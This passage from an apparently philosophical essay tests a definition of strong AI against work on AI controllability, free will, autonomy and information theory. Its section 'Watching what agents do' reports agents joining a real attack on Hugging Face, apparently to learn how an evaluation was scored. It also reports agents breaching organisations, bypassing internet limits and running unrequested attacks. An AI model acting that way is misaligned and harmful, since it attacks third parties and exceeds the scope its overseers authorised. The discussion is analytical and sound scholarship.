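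In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that checking a system in its current form is not enough if it can rewrite itself. In this preprint, he extends Rice's theorem to self-modification to show that no algorithm can determine, for every currently safe system, whether it will still be safe after its next change. He argues that a supervising AI would not help, because a supervisor able to audit a general system would itself be general and need auditing too. He concludes that lasting safety can be certified only for a narrow AI, whose behaviour has stopped changing in the relevant sense.

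This is probably the closest the mathematical literature comes to inferring that a governable system is an ordinary algorithm. But Gumbau Mezquita includes the ability to run any program and to modify itself without limit in his definition of AGI, and a very unintelligent program can have both abilities. His result also concerns a general procedure, so individual programs can be exceptions. For example, a program could rewrite itself every day so that it prints 1 on odd days and 2 on even days. Its behaviour would never stop changing, but anyone could prove that it would never print 3. An operator may also be able to stop a system without certifying in advance that its next version is safe.

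### Yampolskiy's wider case

Besides arguing from computability, Yampolskiy considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and asks what it would mean to control it. His example is a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because it calculates that exercise would be good for them.

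He argues that none of these gives people both complete control and complete safety. If people stay in charge, they may give harmful or contradictory orders. If the AI decides, people may be safer, but they are no longer in control. Implicit and aligned control are trade-offs between control and safety.

He also offers a paradox as an argument against explicit control. If someone orders the AI to "Disobey!", it violates the order whether it obeys or disobeys. This shows that no machine can carry out every order that can be put into words. But a soldier or a toy robot that responds to speech would have the same problem, and both can still be controlled in other ways, such as by sending the soldier home or taking out the toy's battery.

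Yampolskiy also cites impossibility results from other fields. One, from Ashby, is that a controller that responds only to errors can never be perfect. A simple thermostat, for example, detects the weather only through its effect on the room's temperature. If it kept the temperature perfectly constant, it would get no information about the weather and could not respond to it.

The journal version of his argument, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that people can hope for safer AI but not for AI that is 100% safe, and that safer AI is not good enough when humanity's survival is at stake. That may be a sound reason not to build such a system, but it is not a reason to think that any system people cannot perfectly control has a mind.

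Yampolskiy also quotes writers who are less pessimistic about control. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, so one working design would refute it. Baumann put the chance of at least narrowly aligning advanced AI with its operators' goals at about 90%, or 80% after allowing for other people's views. One of his reasons was that designers can choose an AI's structure and goals, while employers cannot choose those of their employees. Yampolskiy replies that such optimism rests on opinion rather than proof, though he finds the same lack of rigour in earlier claims that AI is uncontrollable.

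### Measuring how well people can steer a model

Kalman's test does not work for chatbots, so *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that needs only the model's inputs and outputs. The method treats a conversation as a control process in which the user's prompts are the inputs and a measurable feature of the model's reply, such as its length, is the quantity to control. A value is reachable from a given opening if some sequence of prompts produces it. The model is controllable over a range of values if users can reach every value in that range from every opening.

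Nobody can try every prompt, so they sample prompts and calculate how many they need. Suppose they divide the possible results into N bins and ignore any bin that a random prompt hits with probability less than p. The chance that m independent samples all miss a particular remaining bin is at most (1−p)^m, so the chance of missing at least one such bin is at most N(1−p)^m. To keep this below a chosen risk δ, they need

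m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1−p)

and at least N samples in any case. With 10 bins and p and δ both at 0.05, this comes to 104 samples. The calculation makes no assumptions about how the model works, and it applies to random and deterministic models alike. They then repeat the process for many openings, and in the experiments below they count a value as controllable if users can reach it from at least 90% of them.

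In the main experiment, three small language models had to write stories with a given level of formality, from 0 to 1, and a separate neural network scored the results. After each story, the user told the model the requested and actual scores and whether the story was too formal or too informal. None of the models was fully controllable within five turns when the first prompt contained no examples. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became controllable over the whole range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not.

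Cheng and colleagues also measured how far each story's score was from the one requested, since a model that can reach every score may still miss a given target. Qwen3-4B did best, with a median error of 0.09. The models often overshot, writing a much too casual story after feedback that the last one was too formal, or the reverse.

Image models did worse on some simple requests. Cheng and colleagues asked for between 0 and 20 objects on a white background, and the best model, FLUX-s, had a median error of 3.52 objects. Users had even less control over where an object appeared, and they could not control the picture's colour saturation over the tested range. This is a failure to control saturation by prompting, since anyone with photo-editing software can change it in a finished picture. Similarly, the researchers checked that some input could produce the requested formality scores, even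 though their test prompts did not always do so. They stress that their guarantees hold only for the prompts, openings and measurements that the tester chose.

The most interesting result for the definition is that larger Qwen models were more controllable for formality, among models from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable values that training sets). Even the largest had an average error of about 0.25 without examples, compared with about 0.33 for random guessing. A much simpler explanation than independent thought for the smallest model's resistance to steering is that it is worse at following instructions. If resistance were a sign of independent thought, the smallest model would show the most of it.

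Yampolskiy expects the opposite trend, that human control will decline as AI becomes more capable. Both could be right, since these models are all far less capable than the systems he has in mind, and a model is unlikely to resist a request for a formal story. But the experiment shows that a system can score low on controllability simply because it is incompetent.

### Watching what agents do

More capable systems gave people better reasons to worry in 2026, when developers and testers reported several cases of AI agents acting outside the scope that people had authorised:

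- In July, about 700 OpenAI agents in a security evaluation joined a real attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as the evaluation group METR reported in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*
- Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.
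- On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

Controlled tests give a better idea of how often this happens. In one test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs. The Institute also found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with some safeguards switched off, carried out unrequested attacks on simulated targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web reported this in September in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. The newer model carried out unrequested attacks more often in this comparison, which fits Yampolskiy's expectation better than the formality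 experiment does.

Such rates are hard to turn into a verdict under the definition. In the 122-run test, about 8% of the runs included an unsanctioned action. If one such action puts a system outside control, the verdict may depend on how many runs the inspector has time for. If she judges each run separately, she could classify the same system as strong AI in one run and as an ordinary algorithm in another.

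It is also unclear whose goals the agents were pursuing in these cases. METR judged that the attack on Hugging Face seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked. Nobody had assigned the agents that goal, but it was probably a means to their assigned task, since knowing how a test is scored helps in doing well on it. In Anthropic's case, the misconfigured tests were at least partly a human mistake. These incidents look more like Wiener's bottle factory, where a machine pursues its given goal in a way its owner would have stopped, than like machines choosing their own purposes. But an agent with its own purposes might have taken some of the same actions, so a record of unsanctioned actions is not enough to show whose goals an agent was pursuing.

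The developers could still pause training and evaluations afterwards, which shows that they had not lost control altogether. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*, published in September. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. By 25 September OpenAI had announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed this pause to the incident of 20 September, while the Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, linked it to agents' activity over the summer.

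In Chin and colleagues' terms, the developers had lost control at the level of what particular agents did, but kept it at the level of whether training continued. They did not always use that control in time. According to OpenAI's August *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, so for nine days after the attack began, nobody there knew of a reason to use the off switch.

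OpenAI later found in internal tests that a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The company could not yet steer the model well enough to release it, but it still controlled whether the model was released. In late September it shelved the release planned for October, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

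## Telling self-direction from lack of control

To know whether a system thinks for itself, we need to find out whose goals it is pursuing. Self-direction means acting on one's own goals and reasons, whether or not anyone else could intervene. A prisoner who refuses to inform on a friend is directing herself, although guards control most of her day. A lorry rolling downhill without brakes is out of control but isn't directing itself.

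### Two meanings of autonomy

In robotics, an autonomous machine can work without moment-to-moment human guidance. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, finds this operational autonomy oddly weak by philosophical standards. A self-driving car chooses when to brake, but someone else gave it the goal of driving safely and efficiently from one place to another. Philosophers usually mean something closer to the capacity to "give oneself the law", which Immanuel Kant described in 1785. Totschnig explains this as choosing one's own goal or principle of action, and he calls it full autonomy. His example is an agent that decides by itself to pursue knowledge or justice.

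Self-direction and lack of outside control are two kinds of autonomy, and each can exist without the other. A landmine needs no guidance once a soldier has buried it, but it has no goals of its own. A trainee surgeon may have chosen medicine for her own reasons, even though a supervisor guides every cut she makes.

Kant's idea is stricter than Totschnig's summary of it, because Kant required the law to be a principle that every rational being could adopt. He also thought autonomous people should live under public laws that the state enforces, so he evidently did not believe that governance takes away autonomy.

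### Can a machine change its final goal?

According to Totschnig, most writers on the long-term risks of AI, including Yudkowsky, Yampolskiy and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, think that a rational machine could never have full autonomy. He calls their reasoning the finality argument because it concerns an agent's final goal, which the agent wants for its own sake.

Suppose a machine's final goal is to make paper clips. It predicts that it will make 1,000 paper clips if it keeps this goal, and 1,000 stamps but no paper clips if it switches to making stamps. It scores both options by its current goal, which counts only paper clips, so keeping the goal scores 1,000 and switching scores 0. The machine therefore keeps its goal. The same calculation applies to other final goals, so a rational agent never changes its final goal.

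Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that keeps such a goal and turns the universe into paper clips. Nobody could stop this machine, so it would be outside control on the oversight reading, but it would still be pursuing the goal its makers gave it. If the finality argument is right, a machine can escape all oversight without choosing a final goal.

One objection is that people sometimes change what they live for, as when someone gives up a political cause for her family. Defenders of the argument answer that such people never had a well-defined final goal, because evolution and social influences left them with a muddle of competing drives. Totschnig grants that this is probably true in some cases. Another objection is that clinging to an absurd goal is unintelligent. Defenders reply that a machine may think very differently from us, and Totschnig sees some merit in this reply too.

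Totschnig's main reply is that an agent's understanding of the world affects what it takes its goals to mean. Following Petersen, he asks whether an object shaped like a paper clip still counts as one when the machine has used up all the paper and all the people who might have clipped it. A machine that decided it did not count would leave most of the universe alone. Totschnig argues that specifying the alloy and dimensions would not solve the problem, because technical terms depend on theories that may turn out to be wrong. A modern chemist ordered to collect phlogiston, a substance that earlier chemists believed burning things released, would have to work out what the person giving the order would have wanted if they had known that phlogiston does not exist.

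Totschnig also argues that an agent's understanding affects whether it accepts a goal at all. He reasons that a general AI would know that a goal has authority only if some value or principle supports it, so it would adopt only goals that seemed valid by the values it recognised. He considers this argument incontrovertible, but a machine could understand that nothing further justifies making paper clips and still carry on making them. Similarly, parents who learn that evolution explains their love for their children do not usually stop loving them.

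The argument about meaning is stronger. Totschnig says that a machine that reinterprets its goal as it learns should count, for all practical purposes, as fully autonomous. That may be too generous, since a clerk can interpret an unclear regulation in a surprising way without making policy.

Dennis (2020), in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, rejects the finality argument for a more practical reason. No machine has a perfect model of the world, so a machine that would never knowingly change its goal might do so by mistake. Such a change, though, is more like a brain injury than a decision. Dennis also doubts that full autonomy requires a changeable final goal. A machine with the fixed goal of serving humanity could make paper clips until there were enough and then do something more useful, and she expects many people would call it fully autonomous. She adds that if people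 could specify their values accurately, they might be able to build a fully autonomous machine constrained by those values.

Totschnig is less hopeful and concludes that people cannot expect to keep a human-level AI under control like "a genie in a bottle". This supports a limited version of the definition's inference. If he is right, a machine lacks full autonomy when its makers can permanently fix its final goal. But this concerns control over goals, so a machine that had chosen its own goal might still have an off switch.

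Segerdahl (2022) reads the paper-clip story as projecting an image of today's machines onto future AI, and its critics as wanting to project an image of general human intelligence instead. He questions whether finding the right self-image to project is a meaningful aim.

### List's three conditions

List's test for free will does not require an agent to have chosen its final goal. He thinks that nobody controls everything that shaped their own character, and that judges do not expect defendants to have done so. On his account, something has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

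- It has intentional agency, meaning that it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- It has alternative possibilities, meaning that more than one course of action is open to it.
- It has causal control, meaning that its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

Suppose an AI agent that books travel for a company's staff chooses the 6 a.m. train. Saying that it believed the next train would arrive too late and aimed to get the passenger to a meeting on time helps explain the choice. List treats the success of such explanations as evidence that a system really is an intentional agent. Critics reply that a language model merely produces statistically likely text and may give different answers when users reword a question, which suggests that it has no stable beliefs. List cites Levinstein and Herrmann, who argue that accurate beliefs might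 help a model predict text, and Gurnee and Tegmark, who found representations of space and time inside language models that were robust to changes in the prompts. Neither point shows that the booking agent has a belief about a particular train, but both suggest that researchers could investigate whether it does.

List argues that the second condition follows from explaining what the agent does as a choice. Such an explanation assumes that the agent had several options, compared them in light of its goals and picked one. This condition is hard for a computer to meet, because a program's exact state and inputs determine what it does next.

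List uses two counterfactual tests for causal control. The agent would not have performed the action without the intention, and it would have performed it again with the same intention in similar circumstances. When List votes in a committee, his intention to vote "yes" is a better explanation of why his arm goes up than the exact state of his brain. An engineer could test the booking agent by changing its stored aim from punctuality to low cost and checking whether its bookings change to match. She could then restore the aim and shuffle the list of trains. If that changed the booking, the agent's aims would control its behaviour less than they seemed to.

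None of the three conditions mentions anyone else's power over the agent. Even if the company can cancel every ticket or switch the agent off, the agent meets or fails the conditions for the same reasons. List thinks corporations arguably meet them too, and he cites Hess, who argues that a corporation can act on its own reasons and is not simply controlled by outside forces. If they are right, corporations direct themselves even though owners, courts and regulators have power over them.

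Floridi and Sanders took a more cautious position in 2004. They accepted that artificial systems can be agents, and even moral agents, but thought free will requires special internal states that only humans and perhaps superhuman beings have. They still allowed that artificial agents "could have acted differently had they chosen differently", a passage List quotes as common ground.

However, *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (List, 2012) explains why a conditional of this kind is too weak. Someone whose obsession makes her unable even to try to do anything else might still have succeeded if she had tried. List therefore requires that doing otherwise be possible for the agent, even if the world is deterministic.

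### Alternatives in a deterministic program

His solution is that what is possible depends on the level at which someone describes a system. Suppose the booking agent can be in four exact states, a, b, c and d, and its program works as follows:

a → c

b → d

At this level, a and b each have only one possible next state. But they differ only in a stray digit in memory, so an observer who describes the agent by its beliefs and aims has no reason to distinguish them and groups them into a single state, M. She does distinguish c, in which the agent has decided on the train, from d, in which it has decided on the plane. If she specifies only that the agent is in M, both decisions are possible.

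In List's terms, a and b are microstates and M is a macrostate. The program is deterministic at the level of microstates, since a leads only to c and b only to d, but indeterministic at the level of macrostates, since M can lead to either decision. If the observer also grouped c and d together, M would lead to only one macrostate. A macrostate therefore has alternative outcomes only if its microstates later fall into different groups.

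List says that free will depends on what is possible at the macro level. In The Brains Blog's *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, he compares macrostates to temperature, because many arrangements of molecules can produce the same temperature. In his 2012 paper, he adds that the meaning of "can" depends on what the speaker holds fixed. A traveller can fly to Paris given the available transport, but perhaps not given her bank balance. Someone who says that Brutus could have chosen not to murder Caesar holds fixed Brutus's capacities as an agent, not the full physical history of the world.

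Jesús Zamora, commenting on the blog post, objects that the macro-level description is merely incomplete. Two exact copies of a deterministic system would always do the same thing. A description of today's weather may leave open whether it will rain tomorrow, but that doesn't mean the atmosphere has two real futures.

List had already replied to this kind of objection in the post. Macro-level indeterminism means only that the macrostate does not determine what follows, so pointing to the microstate does not refute it. He adds that there may be no most fundamental level of description. This second reply is weak for a computer program, whose instructions and stored bits are an obvious lowest level for this purpose. If an engineer restored the booking agent to state a and gave it the same inputs a thousand times, it would choose the train every time. List can accept this, because he never claims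 that an agent in state a might end up in state d. The disagreement is about whether an option counts as open when the exact state has already ruled it out.

Incompatibilists think that free will and determinism cannot both be true, because nobody can change the past or the laws of nature, and in a deterministic world these fix everything that anyone does. *No Easy Compatibilism* observes that some compatibilists deny that the past or the laws are fixed, which many philosophers are unwilling to accept, and it discusses List's argument as a newer approach. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, Gebharter (2019) uses a probabilistic model to argue that, given assumptions List is committed to, physical determinism makes it impossible for an agent to do otherwise.

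Almost 60% of the professional philosophers in Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 survey, which List cites, described themselves as compatibilists. They would not necessarily all accept the argument about M, since some compatibilists think that free will does not require alternatives. Incompatibilism would not support the definition either. An incompatibilist who believes that people have free will would ask whether a machine is indeterministic in the right way, and removing its off switch would not affect that.

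List also has to explain how the choice belongs to the agent and is not just chance. He replies that having several options is different from choosing among them at random, and that free will also requires intentional agency and causal control. But in the toy case, M already includes all the agent's beliefs and aims, so these cannot explain why it chose the train over the plane, and it was the stray digit that made the difference. Once the agent has formed an intention, the intention can control which ticket it buys, but the agent had no reason to form that intention rather than the other. This is fairly harmless if the train and the plane were equally good, and more troubling if the agent had good reason to prefer the train.

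Alternatives of this kind are also easy to produce. Describing a pocket calculator only as "about to show an answer" leaves many answers open. List would not say that the calculator has free will, because he counts only the alternatives that appear in the best explanation of a system as an agent.

### Chess programs, thermostats and unpredictability

List ascribes free will to a system only where viewing it as a choice-making agent is clearly better than the alternatives. This excludes a simple chess program that scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score. Its play can be described as making choices, but people can explain it equally well as a function that takes each position on the board to the next. Similarly, someone could say that a thermostat "believes" the room is too cold and "wants" it warmer, but a mechanical description is enough to explain what it does.

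This rule works better for the thermostat than for the chess program. List concedes in a footnote that if the function has to refer to the program's scores for different moves, it may not eliminate the idea of choice. A spectator cannot calculate a strong program's next move by hand, but she may reason that it is trying to win and correctly predict that it will take an undefended queen.

A language model is also a function from its inputs, including any random numbers, to its outputs. It differs from a simple chess program mainly in that describing it as such a function doesn't usefully explain its behaviour. List says that if an AI system is so complex that non-intentional explanations become infeasible in practice, people could reasonably ascribe free will to it. His verdicts therefore depend partly on how well people can explain a system's behaviour. But he treats a good explanation as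 evidence of agency, not as what makes something an agent, so a better explanation would correct a mistaken verdict without changing the system.

Some authors connect free will with unpredictability. List names Krausová and Hazan (2013) and Sanchis (2018) as examples, and refers readers to Hadley (2025) for further discussion. The connection has some appeal, because if somebody could predict everything an agent would do, the agent would seem to have little left to decide. The connection would also link free will to the control clause if control means foresight.

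List replies that people are often predictable because they act for reasons. His friends know that he will order a non-alcoholic drink at a restaurant because they know what he likes, but he still makes a choice. This reply is convincing when the prediction is based on the agent's reasons. It would be more worrying if someone could predict his order from his brain chemistry without knowing his tastes, since his reasons might then seem to play no part. Unpredictability is not enough for free will either way. If it were, Turing's small program on the Manchester computer and every fair roulette wheel would have free will.

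### Do current AI agents have free will?

Martela (2025) argues in *Artificial intelligence and free will* that some existing AI agents have what he calls functional free will. These agents combine a language model with memory, planning and a way of acting. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he examined Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional killer drone with the cognitive abilities of today's uncrewed aircraft. He found that both seem to meet all three conditions. The Debrief quotes him as saying that "we need to assume they have free will" to understand the latest agents and predict their behaviour.

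List's conclusion is more limited. He explains how to judge whether an AI system has free will but doesn't claim that any current system does. He also avoids Martela's contrast between functional and physical free will because it might suggest that the functional kind is inferior. In List's view, free will exists only at the level of agents.

Voyager sets itself tasks such as mining iron and writes code to carry them out, but its designers instructed it to discover as many different things in the game as possible. Because it chooses its intermediate goals but not its final goal, it has operational autonomy but not full autonomy in Totschnig's sense. Its operators can also stop it at any time. If Martela is right that Voyager has free will, a system can have free will while remaining entirely under human oversight. If he is wrong, Voyager must fail one of the three conditions for some reason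 other than being easy to switch off.

Nyholm (2018) objects to treating machines as independent agents for a different reason. He argues that because people initiate, supervise and manage what robots do, we should think of robots as taking part in human–robot collaborations and not as acting on their own. This describes a chatbot that waits for a prompt quite well. List replies that a system may make choices while it is active even if a person has to activate it, and compares an inactive system to a hibernating animal. He also imagines a military drone that monitors a coastline for a long time and responds flexibly to threats that nobody defined in advance. Nyholm's point seems most important for deciding who is responsible for the outcome. It is a weaker argument against self-direction, since an employee may also work on tasks that her manager starts and supervises.

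The public may be less willing than Martela to attribute free will to machines, though the evidence is limited. *Do people believe that machines have minds and free will?* (Astobiza, 2023) surveyed a convenience sample of 25 people in Spain about John, who was sitting in the driver's seat of an autonomous vehicle. Every participant saw two versions. In one, John was touching the steering wheel, and participants answered yes or no to whether he acted freely. In the other, he was not touching it, and they answered the same question about the vehicle.

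Astobiza reports that participants attributed free will more consistently to the human than to the machine (p < 0.002), but his results section does not include the percentage who answered yes to either question. The two versions also differed in whether John was touching the wheel, so the result does not isolate people's views about machines. In a pilot study of 66 people, Thellman and colleagues (2026) found that participants tended more strongly to deny that today's robots have real mental states than to deny that robots could have them in principle. This suggests that some people's doubts are about current technology, not machines in general.

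### An off switch that nobody uses

In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a case that distinguishes being able to intervene from intervening. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and can make him do it, but will intervene only if he sees that Jones is about to decide to do something else. Jones decides on the action for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is responsible for the action even though he could not have avoided it, because Black played no part in bringing it about.

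Suppose an operator watches the booking agent and will switch it off if it is about to break the company's travel rules. The agent compares the trains and books one, and the operator never touches the switch. The agent would have made the same decision in the same way if the operator had been at lunch. If the agent would have been directing itself in his absence, his presence does not seem to change that. With only an off switch, the operator also has less power than Black, because he can prevent a booking but cannot make the agent choose a particular train.

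Some incompatibilists reject Frankfurt's conclusion by asking how Black can tell what Jones is about to decide. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, the case seems to assume determinism, which they think rules out free will. If nothing guarantees it, Jones might still decide otherwise before Black can react.

The case also challenges List's view that free will requires alternatives. In a note to his 2012 paper, List suggests distinguishing limits set by the agent's own state from limits set by its environment. Jones's own state may leave both decisions open, so that only Black, who is part of his environment, prevents one of them. An operator with an off switch is also part of an agent's environment, but leaves the agent more alternatives than Black leaves Jones, because the agent can decide to break the rules and start doing so before the operator stops it.

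An off switch can affect an agent that knows about it, even if nobody uses it. The agent might choose cheap trains only because it expects the operator to shut it down otherwise. That alone would not show that it lacks self-direction, since drivers who keep to the speed limit because of cameras still think for themselves. But an operator who constantly replaced the agent's decisions with his own would leave it much less to direct, so how people use their control matters as well as whether they have it.

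### Goals that someone else designed

Unlike Black, an AI developer has already intervened by training the system. The philosophers Derk Pereboom and Alfred Mele have developed arguments about manipulation that help show whether this training undermines self-direction.

Pereboom describes four cases in which Professor Plum reasons selfishly and murders someone for his own advantage. In the first, neuroscientists produce Plum's reasoning from moment to moment by remote control. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly but have not interfered since. In the third, his family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist. In the fourth, he had an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world. Pereboom argues that Plum is not responsible in the first case and that no difference between one case and the next would make him responsible.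 He concludes that nobody in a deterministic world has the kind of free will needed to deserve blame.

Mele imagines a goddess, Diana, who wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws and complete state of a deterministic universe, so she creates a zygote that she knows will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Ernie becomes a thoughtful adult with good self-control, and does what Diana planned after weighing his reasons. If her plan means that he does not act freely, it is hard to explain why someone who developed from an identical zygote without a planner would be freer. Mele presents this as a serious challenge to compatibilism, but he does not claim that compatibilism is false.

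Compatibilists have two main replies. Some, like Michael McKenna, reason backwards from the ordinary case. If an ordinary adult can be responsible in a deterministic world, and the cases do not differ in any important way, Plum may be responsible in all of them. Others say the cases do differ, for instance because the neuroscientists in the first case keep Plum from governing his own reasoning.

An AI system that works unsupervised after training is most like Plum in the second case and somewhat like Plum in the third. If Pereboom is right, the system's designed goals count against its freedom, but a person's upbringing in a deterministic world also counts against that person's freedom. If McKenna is right, neither does. Showing that machines are less free than people therefore requires finding a relevant difference between design and upbringing.

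Deliberately choosing goals does not distinguish a machine's designers from parents, who also deliberately try to give their children certain values. Ernie would also reason in the same way if a random event had produced his zygote. Designers have more precise control than parents over something like a thermostat's target temperature, but developers of trained systems cannot always get the behaviour they want, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra. A more promising difference is that children usually meet people with other values and can come to question what their parents taught them. A machine that could never question its goals would have less self-direction than most adults. This would be because it lacked an ability, not because somebody had designed it, since a person with an ordinary childhood could lack the same ability.

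Developers can also retrain a system long after building it, which parents cannot do to a grown child. Another of Mele's examples involves a similar change to an adult. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because she has come to value her work above everything else. Her colleague Beth has other interests until brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values overnight. The next day, Beth works just as hard as Ann and for the same reasons, but her values seem less her own because the brainwashers bypassed her ability to decide what to care about.

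A system's first training is less like what happened to Beth, because there may be no earlier agent with values to override. Retraining the booking agent to care about cost instead of punctuality is a closer match, if the agent really has values. So people can reduce a system's self-direction by replacing its goals. But only a system that already had some self-direction can lose it this way, so being able to retrain a system does not show that it had none.

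## Deciding what counts as new information

The creation clause requires a system to create new information and not only process what people gave it. Whether a system meets this requirement depends on how information is defined, because a machine can create a great deal of it by one definition and none by another. Engineers measure information by uncertainty, and mathematicians by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. Some machine-learning researchers now measure what a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, while philosophers ask what someone can learn about the world from a statement.

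### Uncertainty

In 1948 the American engineer Claude Shannon proposed the measure now known as Shannon entropy, which is the average uncertainty, in bits, about the outcome of a random source. If a source X produces outcome x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. Each side of a fair coin contributes ½ × log₂ 2 = ½, so the coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because people can usually guess the result. A coin with two heads has none.

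By Shannon's measure, every toss of a fair coin produces one bit of new information. If that is enough for the creation clause, a machine that only tosses coins satisfies it. A pocket calculator doesn't, because once someone has keyed in 7 × 8, it will show 56 with probability 1, and log₂ 1 is 0. A deterministic program that finds the first proof of a famous conjecture also creates no information by this measure. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that only random variables carry information in Shannon's theory, so anything that is not random contains none.

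A defender could reply that coin tosses are only noise, and that strong AI has to create information about something. Shannon's theory covers this too. The mutual information between X and Y is the average amount by which learning Y reduces someone's uncertainty about X:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows Y. Suppose a burglar was equally likely to use the front or back door, and a witness names the right door nine times in ten. The police start with 1 bit of uncertainty and have 0.47 bits left after hearing the witness, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

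A clerk then types up the statement. Call the door W, the statement X and the clerk's record Y. The clerk works only from the statement, so the record adds nothing about the door for anyone who has already heard the witness, and I(W;Y|X) = 0. The information that X and Y together give about W can be split in two ways:

I(W;X,Y) = I(W;X) + I(W;Y|X) = I(W;Y) + I(W;X|Y)

The term I(W;Y|X) is zero, and I(W;X|Y) cannot be negative because mutual information is never negative, so I(W;Y) ≤ I(W;X). This is the data processing inequality. If the clerk types the wrong door one time in ten, the record is right 82% of the time and gives only 0.32 bits. A perfect clerk would preserve the 0.53 bits, but no clerk or supercomputer working only from the statement could add to them, even by tossing coins.

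The Large Hadron Collider produces 40 million proton collisions a second, and its trigger systems have microseconds to select which ones to keep. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026), in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, describe data collection as largely irreversible, because later analysis cannot recover information that the detectors did not capture. Analysis is still essential, because nobody can see a new particle in raw detector readings, even if they contain all the evidence for it.

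A system can learn more about a source by observing it again, as the police can learn more about a crime by finding a second witness. If observing counts as creating information, then a webcam creates information. If it does not, no system can create information about the source, however much processing it does.

### The shortest program

Shannon entropy is a property of a source, not of any single output. In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a measure for individual strings of symbols. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. So do the first million digits of π, which look random but follow from a short formula. But fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length have a program at least 10 bits shorter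 than the string. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x.

Suppose a program f turns x into f(x). Anyone can build a program for f(x) by taking the shortest programs for x and f, and adding a fixed piece of code that passes the output of one to the other. This gives the bound

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is the length of the fixed code. Apart from this constant, the output cannot contain more information than the input and the program together. Running time does not appear in the bound, so it makes no difference whether f takes a second or a century.

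A chatbot's answer can be far more complex than the question, but the extra complexity must come from its program, its weights or any random numbers it uses. If people supplied all of these, a deterministic system creates almost no new information by this measure. The coin-tossing machine again scores high, because a million tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than a million bits.

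An inspector would also have trouble applying the measure. She can prove that a string is simple by finding a short program that produces it, but proving that a string is complex is harder. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that for any given system of axioms and rules there is a limit L such that nobody can use the system to prove that a particular string has a complexity above L. According to Finzi and colleagues, L is often no more than a few thousand bits, while leading AI models contain terabytes of information.

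Information about something obeys a similar law. Levin (2026), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, a reissue of a paper from 1984, defines the mutual information between two individual strings as

I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y)

where K(x,y) is the complexity of the pair. If a program for both strings has to be as long as two separate programs, the strings have nothing in common. Levin proved that neither deterministic nor random processing of x can increase its information about y, apart from a constant and some room for luck. The chance of gaining k bits by luck falls roughly as 2^−k. A program that guesses at random will hit on a 20-bit password about once in a million tries. Levin compares the general situation to torturing an uninformed witness, who can reveal nothing about the crime.

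These results do not depend on what the processor is made of. If brains are computable, f can be a composer's brain at birth and x everything she has seen and heard. Her symphony then contains no more information than her brain and experience together, plus a constant and any information added by chance. This is an exact version of Turing's suggestion that original work may be the growth of a seed planted by teaching. Anyone who uses the bound to show that machines create nothing needs to explain why it would not show the same about people.

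One possible explanation is that brains are not computable. Levin rejects such explanations with his Independence Postulate, which covers every physical process. It concerns strings that people can specify mathematically but cannot compute, such as a list of all true statements of arithmetic with fewer than 10 billion symbols. According to the postulate, no physically produced string shares more information with such a list than it takes to specify the two of them. Levin's example of a physically produced string is the library of all mathematical publications. If he is right, the library contains almost none of the information in the list, even though it includes a great many true statements from it. The postulate is an assumption about the physical world that his theorem supports but does not prove.

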